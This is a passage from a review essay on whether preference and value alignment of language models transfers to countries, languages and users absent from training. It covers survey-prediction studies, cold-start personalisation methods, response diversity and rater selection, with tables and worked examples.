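| Model | Before training | Random country | Right country | Added by the right country | Share of the gain achieved with a random country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 0.749 | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.019 | 68% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 0.754 | 0.787 | 0.819 | 0.032 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.765 | 0.787 | 0.812 | 0.025 | 47% |
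| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.823 | 0.037 | 82% |
| Distil-Qwen 7B | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.015 | 90% |
| Distil-Qwen 14B | 0.721 | 0.795 | 0.826 | 0.031 | 70% |
| Distil-Qwen 32B | 0.701 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.026 | 79% |

(Averages are safer for the Qwen models. Their separate scores are mostly higher on new questions than on familiar ones, which contradicts the paper's text and may mean that some columns are in the wrong order.)

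After training, all seven models scored between 0.80 and 0.83 when given the right country and just under 0.80 when given a random one. The share varies mainly because some models started much lower than others. Before training, Llama 3 8B Instruct was poor at predicting how people answer surveys in general, whereas the Base version already did so fairly well. The gain from using the right country instead of a random one, between 0.015 and 0.037, is a better measure than the share of how well the models adapted to particular countries.

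Even that amount may be too high, because a model given the wrong country's name applies that country's peculiarities instead of the world average. If error grows with the square of the difference, a model that knew every country perfectly would have twice as much error with a random name as with no name.

Cao and colleagues report in an appendix how the average answer of the 46 training countries scored, which is the obvious baseline for the trained models. It scored only 0.509 for African countries on familiar questions, far below even the untrained Llama models. That figure is probably an error, because a model trained on the same 46 countries scored 0.826 when given a random name. We therefore still don't know how far the trained models beat a simple average.

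### New countries with detailed profiles, and new groups in one country

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) also held out whole countries, but gave the model a profile of each respondent with 11 features, such as religion, income and education. They trained on ten countries from different parts of a cultural map and tested on eight others, including Nigeria, Iran and Vietnam. Average accuracy rose by 16.2 points for the smallest of four models (0.6 billion parameters) and by 5.3 points for the largest (8 billion).

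Zhu and colleagues conclude that values depend largely on personal attributes whose effects carry over between countries. The gain alone doesn't establish this, because the model could again have learned how people usually answer. Swapping profiles between respondents would have tested for that. The researchers instead swapped high and low income within the profiles, and the trained model changed its answers to non-financial questions less often than the original model did. They take this as a sign that the trained model bases its answers on the whole profile, but a model that relied less on profiles in general would also change its answers less often.

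Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, held out groups but not countries, because their dataset, SubPOP, covers only surveys from the United States. They trained models on the answers of 22 groups and tested them on new questions. For those groups, training closed 46.7% of the gap between Llama 2 7B's original error and the error expected from sampling alone. For age groups left out of training, it closed 44.7%.

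As in Group Preference Optimization, the held-out groups shared members with the trained ones. But Suh and colleagues also ran a check similar to Cao and colleagues' control. They asked the model to answer as one education group and compared its predictions with the other groups' real answers. The trained model's errors grew with the difference in education, as expected if it adapts to the group in the prompt. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

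Training included only two of the six education groups, people who did not finish high school and college graduates. Three of the other groups fall between these two, and the fourth, people with postgraduate education, falls just beyond them. The model may therefore have learned to estimate the other groups from their place on a familiar scale, and an unfamiliar culture may not have a place on any such scale.

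### Predicting answers is not the same as responding well

A model that predicts a country's survey answers perfectly may still serve people there badly. Cao and colleagues say that their trained models are useful only for predicting surveys. Alignment concerns what a model says when someone asks for help, and the most common opinion in that person's country may not be the answer they want. Zhu and colleagues found that religion, income or occupation often predicted a person's values in the survey data better than country did.

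*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing responses. The researchers used language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into realistic dilemmas. Each dilemma comes with a response that fits the person's answers and one that doesn't, which gives about 500,000 comparisons. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate Llama 3.1 8B model for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

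Each model learned from the country it was meant to represent, so no country was held out. The experiment tested whether values learned from one survey would affect behaviour in another setting. The models responded to 900 dilemmas, and GPT-5 Mini scored the responses on nine cultural dimensions from a separate study of middle managers. Training reduced the average distance from the country's real scores by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%.

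The researchers also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two responses was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The trained model beat the original 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but its 58% in Brazil was not significantly better than chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the trained model won 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil. The researchers chose dilemmas where the two models' automated scores differed most, so its advantage would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

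The question was about what is typical, though, and people can recognise a response as typical of their country and still dislike it. Agarwal and colleagues note that matching the average view in some countries could mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. Their training changed the models' scores on gender equality very little, perhaps because it conflicted with the models' earlier safety training.

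None of these studies trained a model on people's choices between responses and then tested it on the choices of people in a country left out of training. The closest evidence from real choices is the transfer from PRISM to Community Alignment, where both the people and the responses changed.

### Models make countries too much alike

Cao and colleagues found that every model's predictions, trained or not, varied less between countries than people's actual answers did. PLURAL's five models also understated the differences, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles with DPO and 30% with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

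A model can have a small average error and still miss most of the difference between countries. Suppose 40% of people in one country and 60% in another agree with a statement. A model that keeps 18% of that difference predicts about 48% and 52%, which is off by only about eight points in each country.

Some of this shrinkage is reasonable for a country left out of training, since a cautious guess should stay close to the world average. But PLURAL's models were trained on each country's own data and still became too similar, so leaving a country out is not the only cause.

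Models can also lose the variety of opinion within a country. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this on 12 countries, all of them in the training data. The most accurate model kept half of the spread in people's answers overall, with 70% to 87% in Western, industrialised countries but only 11% in Nigeria. Its accuracy on new questions was 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for always choosing the most popular answer across all countries and 63.2% for choosing each country's own most popular answer.

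In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models on survey answers from 14 countries and tested them on other people from the same countries. After training, the models matched people's answers better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But their answers for people from different countries became much more alike. On a measure of how much answers differ between countries, real people scored 37.9, the original models between 17.5 and 31.2, and the trained models less than 11. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models chose "Do not trust very much" every time, although 54% of the people surveyed had said they trusted people of another nationality somewhat.

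This measure mixes differences between countries with differences between individuals. If 60% of people in each of two countries say yes, a person from one will disagree with a person from the other 48% of the time. A model that always gives the most likely answer will say yes for everyone, so its answers will show no disagreement even if it has estimated both countries' opinions exactly. Zhang, Xu and Zhang had their models answer this way, which accounts for part of the low score. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because when Ziaei sampled answers from two trained models' own probabilities, the spread of answers hardly increased.

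One version of the training in *Aligned but Flattened* left out the United States and Australia. But the paper doesn't report separate scores for these countries, so the experiment can't show how well the model served either one.

### From some languages to others

When training leaves out a country, it often leaves out that country's language too. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang and colleagues (2024) trained a multilingual model on preference data in English alone, in five languages or in 23. Training on English alone also improved responses in other languages, and training on five languages improved responses in languages without preference data more than English alone did. This suggests that variety helps, but the researchers measured the general quality of responses, which speakers of different languages may largely agree about. A model can learn to write clearer answers in Turkish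 from preferences in English without learning what Turkish speakers value.

In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a language model write English conversations between characters from China, Germany, Mexico, Japan and the United Kingdom, and trained smaller models on them. The trained models then answered World Values Survey questions as people from these countries. When the researchers translated the questions into the countries' own languages, six multilingual models still matched people's answers better on average than before training. What the models learned in English therefore carried over to other languages, but this test covered only countries already in the training data.

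In English, the training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 31.6% to 39.7%. In a control, training the model on mathematics problems instead raised accuracy to 32.9% at most, so training on unrelated material accounts for only a small part of the gain.

Reward models may transfer less well. *CRISP* (2026) cites several studies as evidence that a reward model that performs well in general does not necessarily perform well across languages or on preferences that depend on culture.

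For the farmer who speaks only Amharic, alignment would have to carry over to a new country and a new language at once. Cao and colleagues held out Ethiopia but wrote their prompts in English. They also trained and tested two models in Chinese, with results close to those in English, but this doesn't test transfer between languages because the language was the same in training and testing. Liu and colleagues changed the language but kept the same countries. Neither study tested a new country and a new language together.

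### Did more countries help?

Few studies varied which countries they trained on. Cao and colleagues always used the same 46. Zhu and colleagues chose ten countries for their variety but did not compare them with ten that were similar to each other. Suh and colleagues trained on random portions of their data and found that a quarter of it gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement, but this changed the amount of data, not the selection of groups. Group Preference Optimization varied the number of countries, but results did not improve steadily with more of them. *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) adapts models to one Arab country and tests them on others. This is a good way to study the effect of cultural distance, but the paper measures cultural knowledge, not values.

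*Aligned but Flattened* allows one comparison, between training on 14 countries and training on the 12 that remain without the United States and Australia. An appendix gives scores for the group of Nigerians whose answers the models matched worst.

| Model | Before training | 14 countries | 12 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
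| Mistral 7B | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |

Zhang, Xu and Zhang present these scores as a warning that cultural training can harm minorities. However, three of the six models improved for this group when trained on all 14 countries. When trained on 12, all six got worse, and five scored lower than with 14. Answers from Americans and Australians might, surprisingly, help a model predict those of Nigerians if they helped it learn what people's answers have in common. But the smaller set also had 15% fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. It also doesn't test a left-out country, because Nigeria was in both sets. The researchers also picked this group because its scores were low, which makes differences between the columns less reliable.

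## What can be done for a new user before much feedback exists?

Before a new user has given any feedback, the simplest option is to rely on the population average, which serves the preferences the user shares with the raters. On Community Alignment, fitting a model to as many as 50 of a new user's choices did no better than the population average. A developer could also start from the user's demographic attributes, a language model's guess about what they want, or their answers to a few well-chosen questions.

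### Age, gender, race and education

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can learn to predict a person's judgements from these four attributes. They combined five datasets, in which people rated the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, the safety of chatbot conversations and the sentiment of tweets. Altogether, 2,614 annotators gave 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts.

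The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict each rating from the text alone, the text and the annotator's attributes, the text and an identifier for the annotator, or all three. They trained each version 30 times on two splits of the data. One split tested known annotators on new texts, and the other tested new annotators, mostly on texts that other people had rated in the training data. In the second split, even the text-only model could therefore estimate the average rating well.

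For known annotators, attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifier improved them much more, and adding attributes to it made no substantial difference. For new annotators, attributes barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

Orlikowski and colleagues explain the difference by showing that a rare combination of attributes can identify an individual annotator. In the intimacy data, 16 annotators were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was a Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with no more than a high school education. Given the second combination, a model can recall how that man rates tweets. Among known annotators, attributes helped most for people with unique combinations and gave no consistent gain for people with common ones.

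Suppose each annotator's ratings differ from the average by a personal shift that is unrelated to demographics and has a standard deviation of one point. The average shift of 16 people with the same demographic profile is usually about a quarter of a point, so the model learns little from the profile. If only one person has the profile, the model learns that person's whole shift. Applying that shift to a new annotator with the same profile would make predictions worse on average than ignoring the profile.

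Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible interpretation, that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgements more strongly. The test on new annotators can't rule this out, because the training data may contain nobody with the same rare profile. All the annotators were from the United States, so the study can't show whether knowing someone's country would help. A country's name did help a little in predicting survey answers for countries left out of training, but those predictions were about whole populations, and an attribute can shift a group's average while revealing very little about one member.

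### Learning which preferences go together

The alternative is to ask the user questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called CAPE. Since a user won't answer dozens of questions, CAPE uses each answer to predict the answers to other questions. Bose also led the work on LoRe.

CAPE starts with a list of criteria for a problem, such as the level of detail or the use of analogies. Its training data are complete profiles, which record each user's preference on every criterion. For each criterion, CAPE fits a linear regression that predicts a user's preference from their preferences on the other criteria. Each time a new user answers a question, CAPE uses the regressions to update its predictions for the remaining criteria. It then asks about either the criterion with the least certain prediction or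 the one whose answer should be most informative about the others. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to GPT-4.1, which writes the response.

The researchers tested it on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems, with 50 simulated users for each problem. The model considered 15 criteria per problem, and users cared about only two to four on average. In the table, a response written without any information about the user scores 0, and one written with their full profile scores 100.

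| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Commonsense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise that CAPE scored 80.8%, against 68.5% for reinforcement learning. CAPE also needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions to reach the same score. But the population average scored 75.5% without any questions, so CAPE's five questions added only about five points. Reinforcement learning did worse on average than this baseline. On the mathematical problems, it led the model to ask every user the same questions, regardless of their answers.

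The prompted model's poor result fits earlier findings on *PrefDisco*, the benchmark that supplied the simulated users. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on it and found that in 29% of attempts at personalisation, the response suited the user less well than a generic one. The models could use up to five turns but asked only 1.42 questions on average.

CAPE's choice of questions mattered much less than the learned correlations it used to make inferences from the answers. Five chosen questions worked about as well as six random ones. Without the correlations, scores stayed close to the population average however many questions the user answered.

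However, a language model invented the users and preferences behind those correlations, so CAPE learned which preferences that model tends to put together. When three human annotators checked which criteria were relevant in 20 scenarios, the reported accuracy against their majority verdict was 61.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also held out problems instead of users, so the same simulated person may appear in both the training and test data.

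### How one answer can mislead

The invented example below shows how a correlation between preferences helps one user and harms another. In each population, half the people want detailed answers and half want worked examples, but the populations differ in how many people want both.

| Population | Share of people wanting detail who also want examples | Share of people not wanting detail who want examples |
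|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80% | 20% |
| A culture left out of training | 30% | 70% |
| Both, in equal numbers | 55% | 45% |

Before asking anything, a model trained on the raters estimates a 50% chance that a new user wants examples. When the user says they want detail, the estimate rises to 80%, though the model never asked about examples. If the user resembles the raters, including examples is right 80% of the time. If the user comes from the other culture, the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from a true answer, and including examples is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

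A developer could easily miss this because the two populations have identical averages, so comparing how many people in each want examples would reveal no difference. CAPE may also not ask the user about examples, although doing so would correct the error at once. It selects questions whose answers are expected to be more informative, and an answer that the model considers 80% certain carries 0.72 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an even chance.

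Adding profiles from the second culture removes the error but also most of the benefit. In the combined data, the answer about detail raises the chance only from 50% to 55%. To serve both groups well, the model would have to tell them apart, either from the user's country or from their other answers. A model that sorts users into types could do this in principle. Bose and colleagues tried one and found that linear regression worked better, but they didn't test either on a population left out of training. They warn that the learned correlations could carry social biases, and recommend letting users correct what a system infers about them.

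### A language model's guess

If nobody has collected profiles, a language model can supply the starting point. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to estimate how a person would trade one thing for another, such as how many Swiss francs they would pay to save an hour of travel. If the estimate is 30 francs, a train that is 20 minutes faster saves the traveller 10 francs' worth of time, so it is the better choice if it costs only 8 francs more. The method turns such estimates into weights for a choice model that extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options, then updates the weights as the person makes real choices.

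The researchers tested this on 100 people from each of seven datasets. The table gives prediction accuracy before any of a person's choices were known. The language model also received some facts about each person.

| Choices | No information | Language model's guess | Model fitted to other people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercity travel, Switzerland | 25.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Everyday trips, London | 21.6% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
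| Cars, United States | 33.6% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, three Chinese cities | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car, United States | 48.5% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer, United States | 35.1% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The guess improved accuracy by 5 to 40 points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, are somewhat inflated because the baseline without information did worse than chance there.

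Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people a developer would have to survey to match the guess. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes, the number was between about 6 and 40. Measured by accuracy, it was at most about 6, except for beer, where it was about 65. So a developer who can survey 50 people from the new population would usually do better by surveying them than by relying on the guess.

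These datasets cover Switzerland, London, the United States and urban China, but not Africa, South Asia or Latin America. The two car surveys used the same questionnaire, and the guess gained 18.7 points in the United States but only 7.3 in China. Most of this difference comes from Chinese buyers' choices being harder to predict by either method, rather than from the language model having better knowledge of American buyers. The model fitted to other people's choices also gained less in China, 13.8 points compared with 30.5. The guess achieved 61% of the fitted model's gain in the United States and 53% in China. It was more clearly overconfident in China, where its log-loss was worse than with no information (1.150 compared with 1.100), though the difference was not statistically significant.

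Overconfidence slows learning from the person's real choices. On the Swiss data, the researchers had to widen the language model's ranges of plausible values about 16-fold before the method learned as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad range. They used the broad range for every dataset. With it, a few real choices can override a bad guess, but a good guess also soon stops helping. On three datasets, the guess lost its lead in accuracy over starting with no information after a single observed choice.

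Giving the model facts about the person significantly improved accuracy for Swiss travel, London trips and beer, but significantly reduced it for credit cards. In the first three cases, some of the facts bear directly on the choice, such as whether a Londoner has a free travel pass or how often a shopper buys beer. For credit cards, the model received only age, gender and income. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that general demographic attributes reveal little about an individual.

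Choosing a train also differs from choosing between two answers about abortion, because the answers have no prices or travel times to compare. In the credit card data, which disguised the amounts of money, the language model instead rated each feature from −100 to 100. A similar rating might work for features of a response, but this study didn't test it.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Many people find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to describe what they want. PReF, the method of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, keeps the shared features fixed and chooses each pair so that the user's choice reveals as much as possible about their weights. It keeps track of what earlier choices have revealed in a matrix:

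H = βI + the sum of p(1 − p) zzᵀ over earlier comparisons

Here z is the difference in features between the two responses, p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first, β is a positive constant, and I is the identity matrix. The next pair is the one with the largest zᵀH⁻¹z. This value is high when the responses differ in a way that earlier pairs did not.

Suppose β is 1 and a new user has judged four pairs that differ by 2 in detail and not at all in warmth. The user picked the more detailed response twice, so p is 0.5 for each pair. Each pair adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the entry for detail, so that entry rises from 1 to 5 while the entry for warmth stays at 1. Another pair of the same kind would score 4/5, or 0.8. A pair that differs by only 1 in warmth would score 1, so the method selects that pair next.

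In simulation, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and the paper estimates that a user needs 10 to 20. The choice of question mattered much less for CAPE, probably because each of its questions asks directly about one criterion, whereas two random responses may hardly differ in anything the user cares about.

The researchers also tested PReF on 28 volunteer graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. After 15 comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. The features were useful for these volunteers even though they were learned from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a taste for formal or humorous responses. As with FSPO, though, part of the 67% may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

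In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) use UserAlign to find a user's favourite among 20 texts or 40 images generated for a single request, without feedback from other people. The user chooses between two responses at a time. UserAlign predicts these choices by weighting features from an encoder, a general-purpose model that turns a text or image into a list of numbers. It treats every choice as free of error, so each one rules out all the weights that would have predicted the opposite. The next pair is the response that currently looks best and the one that could still beat it by the most.

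They tested this with 960 people recruited online. Some played a character, and the others followed their own preferences. The table covers the second group and shows how often people preferred the selected response to the default response from the language or image model.

| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs | Response picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% | 43.8% |
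| Food suggestions | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% | 43.8% |
| Images | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% | 42.3% |
| Images | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% | 42.3% |

Five choices between two options can distinguish at most 32 possibilities, so five is close to the minimum for reliably finding the best of 20 responses. Most of the gain came from asking for comparisons at all. With standard errors of about four points, chosen pairs were not clearly better than random ones for images. Their advantage was clearest for food after ten comparisons.

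The win rates may overstate how well the method fits individuals. Pădurean and colleagues did not compare the selected response with the one that most people liked best. Participants had also often picked the selected response in earlier rounds, which may have made them more likely to pick it again. Each set of comparisons applies to only one request, so the user has to start again with the next one, and few people would make ten comparisons for every everyday question.

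### Which methods still depend on diverse raters?

The population average depends most directly on the raters, because it consists only of their preferences. A model that uses demographic attributes needs many raters with each profile, and even then a user's profile may not reveal much about their preferences.

CAPE and PReF both need diverse raters, but for different reasons. CAPE assumes that a new user's preferences correlate in the same way as the raters' preferences. PReF starts with no assumption about how a new user's weights are related, so it only needs to learn the right features from the raters. It can therefore work for someone like Cleo, but it needs 15 comparisons where CAPE needs five answers, and it can't choose pairs to test for a feature it didn't learn from the raters.

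Agentic-Priors replaces the raters with information about people from a language model's training text, so its guesses are probably worse for people who rarely appear in text. UserAlign relies instead on the user's own effort, but it can only find the best response in its pool. If the model that generates the pool was trained by its own raters to favor a narrow kind of answer, the pool may contain nothing that suits the user.

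There is no direct evidence that any of these methods would work for the farmer who speaks only Amharic. A cautious developer could start with a language model's guess of the farmer's preferences, treat it as highly uncertain, and let the farmer's own choices override it. But if the guess is no more useful for the farmer than it was for people in Switzerland or the United States, feedback from about 50 other Amharic speakers would usually be a better starting point.

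## Which people and which comparisons should training cover?

A rater's choice gives evidence about a value only if the responses differ on it. Suppose someone asks whether to take a job in another city against their grandparents' wishes. Dora thinks people should defer to their elders, and Eli thinks they shouldn't. Dora's weight on deference is 2 and Eli's is −2, while both give warmth a weight of 0.5. The model offers two responses that both advise the user to decide alone. Both score 0 on deference, but one scores 1 on warmth and the other scores 3. Dora and Eli each have a 73% chance of choosing the warmer response, so their choices don't reveal their sharp disagreement about deference.

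Adding a thousand more raters like Dora and Eli wouldn't help. Their tastes cover both directions, but the labels depend only on warmth because the responses in every comparison are equally deferential. Their disagreement would show up if the first response were compared with a third that advises following the grandparents, with features (1, 1). Dora has an 88% chance of preferring the third response, and Eli has a 12% chance.

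### How alike are models' responses?

To find out whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues compared people's preferences with the output of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60 and chose among four responses to each. One was a model's default, and the researchers had picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position.

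Most of the requests concerned two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (including religion, family ties and deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (which stress economic and physical security) to self-expression values. People's choices varied widely on both dimensions, but the models' English responses were nearly all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range.

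That figure probably overstates the mismatch. It excludes every case where a person chose the default response, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves about three choices to place a typical American on each dimension, so some of the spread between people is chance. The popularity of the default also suggests that many people liked what models already write.

The spread of scores was similar in all five countries, so recruiting in another country would have added little variety along either dimension on these everyday requests. Better responses, however, would have revealed differences among the people already recruited.

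### Responses that differ on purpose

Preference datasets usually contain responses that a model generated independently of one another. In sets of four made this way, Zhang and colleagues found at least one response expressing traditional values for only 15% of requests, and at least one expressing survival values for 30%. If each response had the same 4% chance of expressing traditional values, a set would need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of including one. Choosing words more randomly didn't reliably help.

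Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". This raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, though they named neither in the instruction.

They then tested whether a model could learn each value from the resulting data. They took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and 608 for testing, and built three versions of the dataset with different responses. For each value, GPT-4o chose the response that best expressed it, and they trained models on those choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged Llama 3.1 8B to express the value more strongly after fine-tuning and DPO than before.

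| Value | One model, independent responses | 21 models, independent responses | One model, deliberately different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Across two models, four training methods and four values, the deliberately different responses gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. Responses from 21 models were a poor substitute because the models tend to write similar things. Since the prompts and the judge stayed the same, this is good evidence that response variety determines which values a model can learn from training.

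The test is weaker evidence about people, because the "rater" was a single model that applied one value to every request and also graded the outcome. The test also didn't measure whether anyone would like the new responses. Asking a model for "diverse values" can bring out only the values it associates with that phrase, so a disagreement that matters in a small community could still be missing.

Zhang and colleagues used this sampling to build Community Alignment, but Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from fitting new users individually on that dataset. Varied responses can reveal personal differences, but a particular method may still miss them. The raters were also less varied than the dataset's five languages suggest. All of them read the task instructions in English, and the recruiter screened for some English proficiency, which excluded people who speak only Hindi or Portuguese.

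### Who picks the model for everyone else?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports an experiment that varied which people chose a language model. Each small group picked one of 21 models by average rating, and the researchers measured how well the choice suited others. In four versions, they drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample meant to match the national population. In three more, they drew 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over. They repeated the draws many times, separately for the United States and the United Kingdom.

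The study measured a population's welfare by its average rating of the chosen model and by how often its members rated that model highest in the opening turn of a conversation. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that served the population badly. To see why, suppose people rate one model 4 points higher than another on average, but the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 25 points. Choosing by average rating, a random group of ten people would pick the worse model 31% of the time, and a group of a hundred would do so 5% of the time.

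Sampling more people doesn't correct for leaving some groups out. A larger sample of men is only more likely to pick the model that men like best. In the American data, groups of 100 men chose models that were worse for the whole population than the models chosen by representative groups of 100. More generally, sampling from only one group tended to lower the welfare of people outside that group.

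Groups of 100 White Americans, however, appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left people who weren't White worse off. A developer who looked only at average welfare would have preferred the all-White group.

No model suited everyone, no matter which group chose it. The most popular model in the United States was people's top choice at most 45% of the time when it was among the four responses.

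The experiment uses real ratings but involves no training. A group could affect other people only by picking a finished model, whereas raters in training can change individual features of a response. The people choosing also came from the same national samples as the people they chose for, so a representative group would include some of the women whose welfare the researchers then measured, while a group of men would not. The results may therefore somewhat overstate how much excluding women lowers their welfare.

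### Two options or three

Even with the right people and varied responses, the form of the question limits what developers can learn. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) ask whether single choices from an unlimited number of people would reveal how tastes are distributed across the population.

Comparisons between two responses can't always show what people disagree about. If half the people put weights w on features such as length and formality, and the other half have exactly opposite weights, every pair of responses splits the population evenly, whatever w is. The same even split would appear if people disagreed only about length, disagreed only about formality, or had no preferences at all.

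Adding a third option can reveal a difference between populations that two-way comparisons miss. Suppose a short, a medium and a long response have lengths of −1, 0 and 1. In one population, half the people give length a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2. In the other, everyone is indifferent to length.

| Choice offered | Divided population | Indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Long or short | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
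| Long or medium | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Short, medium or long | 44% / 12% / 44% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

Few people in the divided population choose the medium response, because it is nobody's favourite. A two-way choice hides this.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general theorem from econometrics, which shows that one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights under several conditions. Rewards must be a weighted sum of known features, and extreme tastes must not be too common. The features must vary freely in every direction, so a third response that treats elders the same way as the other two would reveal nothing about Dora and Eli. People's tastes must also be unrelated to the responses they see. PRISM doesn't meet this last condition well, since participants wrote their own prompts and continued with the model they had rated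 highest.

The theorem concerns how tastes are distributed across users, not what any one user prefers. A developer who knows that half of users want long answers still can't tell whether a new user is one of them.

The researchers also ran a simulation with three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice between phrases. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between estimating each user's type and training a model for each type. The table shows the accuracy of the best available model for each type.

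| Training | Type 1 | Opposite of type 1 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types known, large dataset | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

The third option helped the opposed types, as the theory predicts, but accuracy stayed far below what was possible with known types. The third option also slightly reduced accuracy for the remaining type. An identifiable distribution can still be hard to estimate from a finite dataset.

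### Asking the same person again

Two-way comparisons regain much of their value when the same person makes several. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairs determine how much weight a person gives each feature, though the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features. Learning how divided a population is on one question takes much less data.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that two answers per person to the same question are enough. They measure lasting differences between people as the gap between how often two people disagree and how often one person, asked twice, changes their answer. In the divided population above, two people choosing between the long and medium responses disagree 50% of the time, but one person asked twice changes their answer only 21% of the time. If everyone were indifferent, both rates would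 be 50%.

An even split can also come from raters who have no answer but must choose. Letting raters abstain shows how many there are. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers from the same rater on a smaller part of the data, which would leave most of the budget for new raters. Their proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given that person's tastes. Raters who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make differences between people look more lasting than they are.

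Repeated comparisons by the same person also help recover the average reward, which can't be recovered from anonymous comparisons. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) ask how many times each person must judge the same pair of models on the same task before the models can be ranked by average reward. They prove that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two models' averages.

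One of their methods estimates the true difference in reward by summing a series, and each repeated comparison adds a term. If the true difference is 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten. More people reduce the random error around these averages but don't bring the averages closer to 1. A simpler method, which caps each estimate at the largest possible difference, can need repeats that grow with 1/Δ², so a gap Δ one tenth as large can take a hundred times as many.

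Existing data rarely contain such repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user.

### Does it matter more who rates or how?

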